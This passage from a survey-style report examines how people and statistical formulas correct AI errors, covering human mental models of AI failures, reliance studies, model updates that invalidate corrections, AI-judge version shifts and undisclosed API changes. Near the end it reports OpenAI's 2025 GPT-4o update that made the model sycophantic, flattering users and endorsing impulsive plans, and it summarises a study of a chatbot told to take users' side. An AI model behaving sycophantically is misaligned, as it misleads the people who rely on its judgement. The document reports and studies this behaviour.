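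Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, use human scores to choose AI judges separately for each answer. For each of ten judges, they train a small model to predict from an answer's length, complexity and topic whether that judge will agree with a human expert. They then average the scores of the judges that seem most reliable for that answer, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. These averages matched the experts' rankings more closely than the scores of single judges or fixed panels did. But scores that rank answers well can still be too high or too low on average, and the user would have to correct that bias separately.

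## Whether people can learn an AI's errors by experience

Many users correct an AI system by judgement instead of a formula. For example, an editor who has caught a language model inventing page numbers starts to check every one. To correct errors this way, a person has to notice that certain outputs tend to be wrong, remember this when a similar output appears, and adjust by the right amount. Researchers call a person's informal understanding of when an AI is right or wrong a "mental model".

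### Which errors people learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to test which patterns of error people can learn. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents when they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could also press a button that gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

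In the simplest version, Marvin failed on all objects with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and on nothing else. Workers gradually learned this pattern. They scored lower when the errors followed two such patterns, and usually when the objects had more visible features. They kept improving when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the pattern, as long as it never failed on others. But when it failed on 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%.

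That last result may look worse than it was. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the pattern then earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers who stopped trusting Marvin altogether lost little. But the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so typical users may learn less well. A simple table of failures would show a gap between 15% and 85% after a few dozen cases, if the user knew which features to tabulate.

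One worker's choices show how uneven the learning can be. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. After further losses, the worker learned about the blue ones too, but then accepted bad advice on a red one again. The worker began to treat all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds.

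People can also learn to reinterpret an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people animations of coloured dots, each with an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

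When the AI was overconfident, participants correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. An ideal observer would have reached 97%. Participants did about as well with an underconfident AI. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they improved only from 42% to 69%. In that condition, 44% of them largely failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

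Li and Steyvers describe this learning as a mental form of Platt scaling, in which a person adjusts the AI's stated confidence using a slope a and a constant b that change with experience. After each answer, the person changes b by a learning rate times the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and the chance they had given the AI of being right. The slope changes in a similar way. In the overconfident condition, participants started with b at about 0.62 and a at about 0.55, so they gave an answer stated at 90% confidence an 86% chance of being right. If that answer was wrong, b fell by the learning rate of 0.46 times 0.86, or 0.40, which lowered the chance they gave an answer stated at 50% confidence from 65% to 55%. By the end, they sided with the AI when its confidence was above about 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%, so they had adjusted in the right direction but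 not quite far enough.

### When the truth comes late or never

Participants in both experiments learned the truth within seconds, which is rare outside a laboratory. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without such feedback. In their largest experiment with a language model, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from GPT-4.5 on five of them, either in a conversation or as a bare statement of the answer. For each student, the model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the model always gave the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

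| Advice on the fifth question | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The model's record on four questions made a large difference when students got feedback but no detectable difference when they didn't, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Feedback had shown the students in the 67% group that two of their other four confident answers were wrong and that the model had been right every time, so it was reasonable for them to believe it. A good record gives users little protection against a kind of error that has not yet occurred.

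In an earlier experiment without feedback, the students were unsure about the fifth question, and about 90% of them switched to the model's answer whether it had been right or wrong on the first four. When the researchers asked afterwards how often the model had been wrong, students with the always-wrong model rated its errors as more frequent than students with the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). The students seem to have had some sense of the model's errors but not to have used it when deciding whether to switch.

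Prior knowledge also affects whether people detect a false argument. On the first question, which students had answered confidently, 84% switched answers when the model argued for the correct answer and 57% switched when it argued for the wrong one. On questions they were unsure about, students were no more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. Users therefore seem least able to detect errors on the questions where they most need advice.

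Neither Jones and colleagues nor Li and Steyvers tested delayed feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that advice about diet or money may take a long time to prove right or wrong, that a failed job application can have many causes, and that some questions never get a clear answer. A written record lets the user match a forecast to its outcome months later without having to remember either, but it can't help if nobody ever learns the outcome.

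### How much weight to give the AI

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that the same person can do both. In their experiment, first reported in 2023, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had been trained only on X-rays. The researchers compared each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

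The AI's predictions agreed with the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing these predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

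logit(final estimate) = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × logit(own estimate).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by four. The correct answer is 50%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist would say only 30%.

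Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit but would not by itself make decisions worse. Some decisions got worse because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a shadow estimates a 60% chance of one, while the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent will raise the 60% estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a shadow like this one is a real abnormality, the radiologist should lower it. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent pointed in the wrong direction, and in those cases seeing the prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

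This experiment also compared radiologists' judgement directly with a formula. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, the method behind Platt scaling, to the AI's predictions and the estimates that radiologists had made without seeing them. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the regression scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists had useful information to add, but the formula combined it with the AI's predictions better than most of them did. The researchers tested the regression on the same cases they used to fit it, but this probably inflated its score very little, because it had only three coefficients and they fitted it to thousands of assessments.

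The radiologists had studied fifty example X-rays with the AI's output before they began, but the experiment did not test whether months of feedback would have improved their use of the AI. Based on the radiologists' behavior in the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital should usually leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

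Other studies have also found that people often fail to get the most from an AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most work with current language models. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the two together did 0.46 better than the person alone.

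They illustrate this with an experiment in which similar participants worked on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On bird photographs, they scored 81% on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would fit the students' difficulty in detecting false arguments on questions they were unsure about.

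Showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average in the 106 experiments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject good advice. Users therefore need to know their own error rate as well as the AI's to decide how far to trust the AI.

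### Errors that people keep

People who work with a biased AI can also pick up its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was right on 50 of the 60 images but always wrong on the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students who had the AI's help misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

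In a second experiment, participants classified 60 images with the AI and then another 25 without it. They kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports similar learning across several tasks and types of AI, including a widely used image generator.

This could also undermine corrections by formula. People who check an AI's labels after working with it for months may have begun to make some of the same errors. A correction fitted to their answers would leave those errors in place. An organization can reduce this risk by having people who have not used the system check some cases without seeing its output.

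### Telling users about a known error

Warnings can help people resist an AI's bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same kind of diagnosis task and told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but the first did more to stop students from following bad advice and acquiring the AI's bias. A general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the bias they acquired. In the last experiment, the warning gave some protection, but students with the AI still made more errors than students without it. People could already do this task well alone, so using the AI had little benefit to offset its errors.

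*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. But it had no detectable effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

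The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. The confidence intervals for the last two outcomes include a benefit of nearly 0.2 standard deviations, about as large as the effect on trust, so the warning may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. Warnings can also backfire. In the exploratory study *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took an AI's disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more.

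None of these warnings identified which outputs to distrust. A user who hears that an AI is wrong 20% of the time can only become more cautious about every output. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which reports the hotel-review and bird experiments, proposes telling users how well the AI performs on particular kinds of cases. Users then don't have to discover the pattern themselves, but they still have to remember it and decide how much to adjust.

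### What people can do that a formula cannot

People often know things that the AI does not. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor knows that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, but the medical record doesn't mention it. A regression can use such facts only if someone records them in a consistent form for many past cases. Weather forecasters, who had MOS as a first guess and received daily feedback, also made more accurate forecasts than MOS for decades.

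A person may also learn from one failure. Suppose a language model summarizes a contract and includes a clause that a later amendment deleted. A lawyer who catches this can guess the cause and check the amendments in every later summary. A regression would need a variable for amendments and enough failures to estimate their effect. The lawyer's guess might be wrong or too narrow, like the worker's early belief that Marvin failed only on small red circles. But checking a few amendments takes little time, and it can prevent errors long before there is enough data to fit a regression.

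Understanding a failure can also let people avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers planted faults in an AI that controlled the player's units. One fault made the units stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemies elsewhere before turning the AI on. Correcting the AI's outputs can't prevent the failure, because the correction applies only after the AI has acted.

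Users can use a formula to combine these strengths. People can suggest which features to record and give their own estimates before they see the AI's, and a fitted formula can then weight each estimate. The radiologists' regression worked this way, but the radiologists did not know that their estimates would be combined with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people who do know might change what they report. For example, a radiologist who expects the formula to pull every estimate towards the AI's might exaggerate to compensate, which would make the fitted weights wrong.

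## How a model update breaks a learned correction

A vendor can improve an AI judge and make its users' corrected figures worse. Take the judge from the earlier example, which passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. When half of a system's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them, and the Rogan-Gladen formula converts that to the right figure of 50%. Now suppose an update raises the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of the answers. A user who still applies the old error rates gets

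(0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25/0.6,

or about 42%. The raw figure is five points too high, but the corrected one is eight points too low.

This is a stale correction, meaning one fitted to an earlier version of the system. It corrects for an error the judge now makes less often. If the specificity rises by d, the corrected figure is too low by (1 − θ)d/J, where θ is the true share of correct answers and J is the old sensitivity plus the old specificity minus 1, here 0.6. When 90% of the answers are correct, the corrected figure is less than two points too low, because few answers are wrong, while the raw figure is seven points too low. For this judge, the stale correction is worse than no correction when the true share is between 25% and 79%.

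Someone tracking one system from month to month would see its corrected score drop from 50% to 42% and might conclude that the system had got worse, even though only the judge had changed.

The judge's bias no longer cancels in prediction-powered inference, so that estimate is also wrong, though by less. If the old judge labeled the checked answers and the new judge labeled the rest, the change of judge alone makes the two pass rates differ by five points. With the weight of 0.61 from the earlier example, the estimate falls from 50% to 47%. With a weight of 1, it falls to 45%.

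### Three kinds of change in a judge

Real updates rarely change only one error rate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges, models whose weights anyone can download and keep fixed: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The judges scored research proposals from a set of 348, which came from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026 and had ratings from human reviewers. Both versions of each judge got the same prompt and settings. The researchers registered their main tests in advance, including a test of the common assumption that newer judges are harsher.

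They describe a judge as a measuring instrument:

score = g(w · c + b).

Here c is the judge's assessment of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight the judge gives each criterion, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. An update can change any of these, and each change affects a user's correction fitted to the old scores differently.

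If only b changes, the scale shifts but the proposals stay in the same order. The user can convert the new scores to the old scale and keep the old correction. If w changes, some proposals change order. Two proposals with the same old score can now get different scores, so no conversion that uses the score alone will match the two versions. If g flattens, the judge gives almost every proposal the same score, and no correction based on that score can separate them.

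Each of the three updates was mainly of a different kind. The table gives the average shift in standard deviations of the scores, across 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Update | Average shift | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs of proposals tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

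Two of the three judges became more lenient after their updates, so newer judges are not always harsher. Three updates are too few to show whether judges more often become more lenient or stricter, and in a later test by the same researchers, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

Qwen's scale mostly shifted. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 standard deviations.

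Gemma's average shift was small and could be due to chance, but it combined large changes in opposite directions. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the top third. Gemma 4 was also the better judge. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five versions in the study.

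A regression can correct a gap that changes sign. The straight line in the three-day temperature example did so because the raw forecast showed which days were cold. Gemma 3's scores, however, were a poor guide to which proposals were weak. When Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones on the whole pool, the standard deviation of the gap between versions fell only from 1.33 points to 1.29 for Gemma 3 and from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen, a reduction of less than 8% in both cases.

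Much of that variation was noise for Qwen, so its result is less discouraging than it looks. When both versions scored the proposals a second time, the reliability of the gap between their scores was only 0.25 for Qwen, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. It was 0.81 for Gemma, so most of the variation there was a real difference between the versions. Features of the proposals, such as their length and the reviewers' ratings, accounted for 46% of the variance in Gemma's gap. A conversion that used such features could do much better than one based on scores alone, although a user would not have reviewers' ratings for new proposals.

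Converting the average is easier than converting individual scores, at least when the change in scale is mostly a shift. A line fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed 76% of Qwen's average shift, while a line fitted to 80 typically removed only 25% of Gemma's. The choice of proposals also mattered. In an earlier attempt, Zhang and Yang used 24 proposals from a specially constructed set, all of which Gemma 3 had scored between 6 and 8. That range was too narrow to estimate a slope, and the resulting line increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

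After the update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it seemed lenient mostly because of where that score happened to fall. The new version could still tell the proposals apart, but it failed to turn its assessments into distinct scores. It wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version had not done. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the spread of the scores from 0.31 points to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. The same update did not make scores cluster this way on 48 code-review tasks, so one user's good experience with a new version may not carry over to another user's task.

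Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without an update, because a judge's scores vary from one run to the next. Rerunning Mistral Small 3.1 replaced 38% of its top group. In a separate comparison that accounted for this variation, total turnover was 34 to 52%. Turnover after a version change exceeded the average from rerunning the same version by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. An update changes which proposals a user picks even if they select by rank and so have no scale to correct.

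One possible explanation is that newer models contain more information about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same neutral facts about each proposal. The average gap changed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The facts about the proposals covered few of the defects that reviewers had found, so the test does not rule out that expert evidence would help.

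The versions also responded differently to misleading text. When the prompt included a list of defects that belonged to another proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30. A user who had learned with Qwen 3.5 to add a point back whenever a proposal came with critical comments would, with Qwen 3.6, be adding about three times as much as needed.

### Forecasts and simulated surveys

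In 2025, √3 scaling, which moves forecasts away from 50%, lowered the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by about 6%. A year later, a team from Bridgewater and MIT that included one of the AIA Forecaster's developers applied the same scaling to forecasts by a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). On 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, the scaling raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The team did not test whether an increase of this size could be due to chance.

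The questions and the forecasting procedure changed along with the model, so the newer model may not be the cause. The AIA Forecaster combined several forecasts and searched again to settle disagreements, while Yuan and colleagues scaled the forecast from a single run. A single run contains a good deal of random error, and multiplying its log-odds by √3 multiplies that error too. Averaging ten runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster lowered its Brier score to 0.1417. The prompt for GPT-5.1 also stated that its score would penalize overconfidence. Isolating the model's effect would require running both models through the same procedure on the same questions.

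The scaling also made some related forecasts less consistent. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and, when asked separately, also gives the opposite outcome 60%. These should total 100%, but they total 120%. Scaling by √3 turns both into 67%, for a total of 134%. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the average squared error of this kind rose by 61%.

Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents have similar reasons to check each release. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave a model one real person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and had it answer a different questionnaire as that person. They did this for 40 people per pair of questionnaires, then compared the correlation between the two sets of scores with the true correlation among 2,058 people. The table shows results for three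 70-billion-parameter releases of Llama on the same 14 pairs.

| Release | Pairs with the right direction | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13 of 14 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13 of 14 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10 of 14 | 0.403 |

The newest release did worst on both measures. With so few pairs, the difference in direction could easily be chance, and Lee and Wang call the ranking "indicative only". They did not fit a correction, but a change of direction would be especially damaging to one. If an old release reports every correlation at twice its true size, a researcher can correct it by halving its figures. But if a new release gives −0.2 for a pair whose true correlation is 0.2, halving it gives −0.1, which still has the wrong sign.

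### People who learned the old version

A person's informal sense of when to trust an AI can also go stale. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible to the extent that the new version gets right what the old one got right. The compatibility score is

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. The paper gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The new version makes fewer than half as many errors, but the doctor now accepts them.

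*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter account from the same year, describes a test of this in the assembly-line game with the AI adviser Marvin. An update halfway through the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin's errors all fell within the old pattern. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors outside that pattern. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin stayed the same, and those with the incompatible update did worse.

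Because workers lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and earned only 4 for accepting right advice, a more accurate adviser could cost them money. Suppose Marvin is wrong on one recognizable fifth of the objects and a worker has learned which. The worker accepts the other 80% of the advice and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. After the update, Marvin is wrong on 15% of the objects, all of them outside the old pattern. A worker who keeps to the old rule now earns

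0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

Once the worker has learned the new pattern, the average rises to 3.4 cents a round. That is 0.2 cents more than before the update, but while relearning, the worker earns 3 cents a round less. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update lowers the worker's total earnings if relearning takes more than about five rounds. In the earlier experiment with Marvin, one worker took about 45 rounds to learn a simple pattern.

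Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000, to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. The retrained models were better at telling the two outcomes apart every time, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a larger change than most updates, so these scores may be lower than is typical.

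A developer can raise compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimizes:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

In these tests, a small penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a large one reduced accuracy noticeably. Martinez, Gal and colleagues adapted the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), since an error matters most to the people who have learned to rely on the AI for that kind of case. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Only someone who trains the model can use either method, so people who buy access depend on the vendor to do it.

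People have an advantage over a fixed formula because they keep learning. The participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment changed their judgement after every answer, so people like them would begin adjusting to an update at once, provided they promptly learned the correct answers.

### Changes nobody announces

Users can prepare for an update only if they know about it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not proactively announce an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that its release notes had contained too little information.

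OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

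The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. Anyone who collected ChatGPT's answers that week to measure how often it wrongly agreed with them would have mixed outputs from the old version, the new version and the new version with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o. An average error rate from those answers would not describe any of the three. The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

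Developers who reach a model through an API, an interface for programs, often have more control over which version they use than people who use a chatbot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented how a developer could request one fixed version. But many developers use a general name, or alias, that the company can point to a newer model. Only two of the nine published a list showing which version each alias currently meant. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

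That study measured what companies disclose, and a company that discloses little may also change little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one a particular model served by a particular company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the same short prompt and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The rate was about 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and about 0.8 at Chutes.

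Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A hosting company can alter how such a model behaves without retraining it, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save money or by moving the model to different hardware. The method does not distinguish these causes. It is also sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, so many of the changes may have been too small to affect a correction. It works only where the service reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

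An AI system can change even when the model version is fixed, because the model is only one part of what a user interacts with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) alongside further training and lower-precision weights. Companies can also change the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, or send some requests to a different model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts these changes with updates to ordinary software components, which developers can test before choosing to adopt.

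Corrections may not transfer between companies that serve the same model either. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs GPT-5 models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not use. If that filter stops an AI labeler on Azure from labeling some violent posts, a correction fitted to its labels will account for the missing posts, so it will be wrong for the same model on OpenAI's service. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stored each model's weights. None of the nine AI companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one described in the company's published evaluations.

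## Keeping a correction valid when models keep changing

Canada's weather service introduced MOS forecasts in 1986 and had dropped them all by 1989. Wilson and Casati, in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, recall that the model was changing more often and a second model had doubled the work of developing equations. The service went back to perfect prog, whose equations need no archive of model forecasts. For wind, it also tuned those equations to the current model using a small recent sample. The tuned equations stayed in use until 2000, although the model changed several times. Wilson and Casati think the quality of the equations must have declined, but no forecaster complained.

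### Blending old cases with new ones

By the mid-1990s, the short-range forecasts were poor enough that the service wanted a form of MOS that would remain valid when the model changed. It introduced updateable MOS in 2000. A computer can fit a regression using only certain totals, such as the sums of the forecasts, the observations, and their squares and products, without the individual past cases. The Canadian system keeps separate totals for each model version and recalculates the equations about once a week. After a model change, it can combine the old and new totals using any weights the developers choose.

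Cases from the new model version enter the equations once there are about 30 of them. Each new case can count for up to 1.6 cases, and the weights on the old cases shrink to keep the total equivalent to 300, which the developers consider enough for stable equations. Once there are roughly 300 new cases, the old ones drop out. Gagnon and Casati (2016), in *Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada*, estimate that collecting 300 cases takes about two years, because summer and winter have separate equations.

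In the meantime, the correction can be too large. Suppose the old version was 3 degrees too cold and the new one is 1 degree too cold. With 35 new cases at the maximum weight, the new version makes up 56 of the 300 effective cases, so a correction for the average error adds 2.6 degrees, 1.6 more than the new version needs. With 150 new cases at that weight, it adds 1.4 degrees, which is 0.4 too many.

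The system's first model change came on 11 September 2001, when the service replaced the land-surface component of its regional model. The service had already run the new version in parallel for six weeks, so the first equations used about 35 cases from the new version and several hundred from the old one. Over the next three weeks, at about 220 stations, the raw temperature forecasts were too cold and the corrected ones slightly too warm. The equations still relied mostly on cases from the old version, whose errors over the day had been larger. Even so, they beat perfect prog for temperature and wind. They put the wind speed in the right category 53% of the time, compared with 36% for perfect prog and 39% for the raw model. For rain, they were only slightly better than perfect prog, mainly in the first 18 hours.

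Those comparisons don't isolate the benefit of blending. Wilson and Casati present another test, in which equations that included new cases had a smaller typical temperature error than equations based on old cases alone. Both were much better than the raw forecasts.

Blending is most useful when a correction has many coefficients to estimate. A correction that only removes the average error can switch to new cases much sooner. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the average of 35 daily errors has a standard error of about 0.5 degrees, far less than the 1.6-degree overcorrection in the example.

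A user of an AI forecaster could combine data from old and new versions by giving each version its own offset, as Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling did for each source of questions. But the versions would share a slope, which would be wrong if the old version's forecasts were too close to 50% and the new version's were too extreme.

### Short windows and Kalman filters

A service can also fit its correction to the last few weeks and let older cases drop out, without keeping track of versions. The Australian and global tests of AI weather models used windows of 30 and 60 days. A Kalman filter instead updates the correction after every observation. In its simplest form, the estimated bias b changes by

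new b = old b + K × (latest error − old b),

where K, the gain, sets how quickly the estimate responds. The table shows how these methods handle a sudden change in a model's bias, assuming independent daily errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

| Method | Days to remove half the old bias | Days to remove 90% | Random error in the estimate, in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 60 days | 30 | 54 | 0.4 |
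| Average of the last 30 days | 15 | 27 | 0.5 |
| Kalman filter, K = 0.05 | 14 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Kalman filter, K = 0.2 | 4 | 11 | 1.0 |

Faster adaptation makes the estimate noisier. A full Kalman filter sets K according to how fast the bias usually drifts and how noisy each error is. A user who knows the date of an update can do better by raising K for a few weeks and then lowering it again. The Canadian service tried Kalman filters in the 1990s but chose updateable MOS, mainly because it also worked for categories such as cloud amount, and partly because it was easier to run and could use many predictors.

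For AI judges, the number of checked verdicts in the window matters more than the window's length in days. If people check ten verdicts a week, a 30-day window would contain about 43. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the earlier example, was wrong on 12% of runs and inflated the pass rate by ten points. For a judge like that, an estimate of the inflation from 43 checks would have a standard error of about five points.

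### Rerunning the new version on old cases

Weather services can get years of data on a new model without waiting by running it on past dates to produce "reforecasts". ECMWF's *Atmospheric general circulation component*, a technical page for an earlier model version, describes 11 reforecasts for each calendar date in each of the most recent 20 years, or 220 per date. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, the centre's latest version went live on 13 May 2026, and the reforecasts switched to it the same day. *GEFSv12 reforecast dataset for supporting subseasonal and hydrometeorological applications* describes the 31 years of reforecasts, from 1989 to 2019, that the US service prepared for version 12 of its global ensemble. For an earlier version, the service had run 11 forecasts for every day since late 1984, or more than 100,000 in all.

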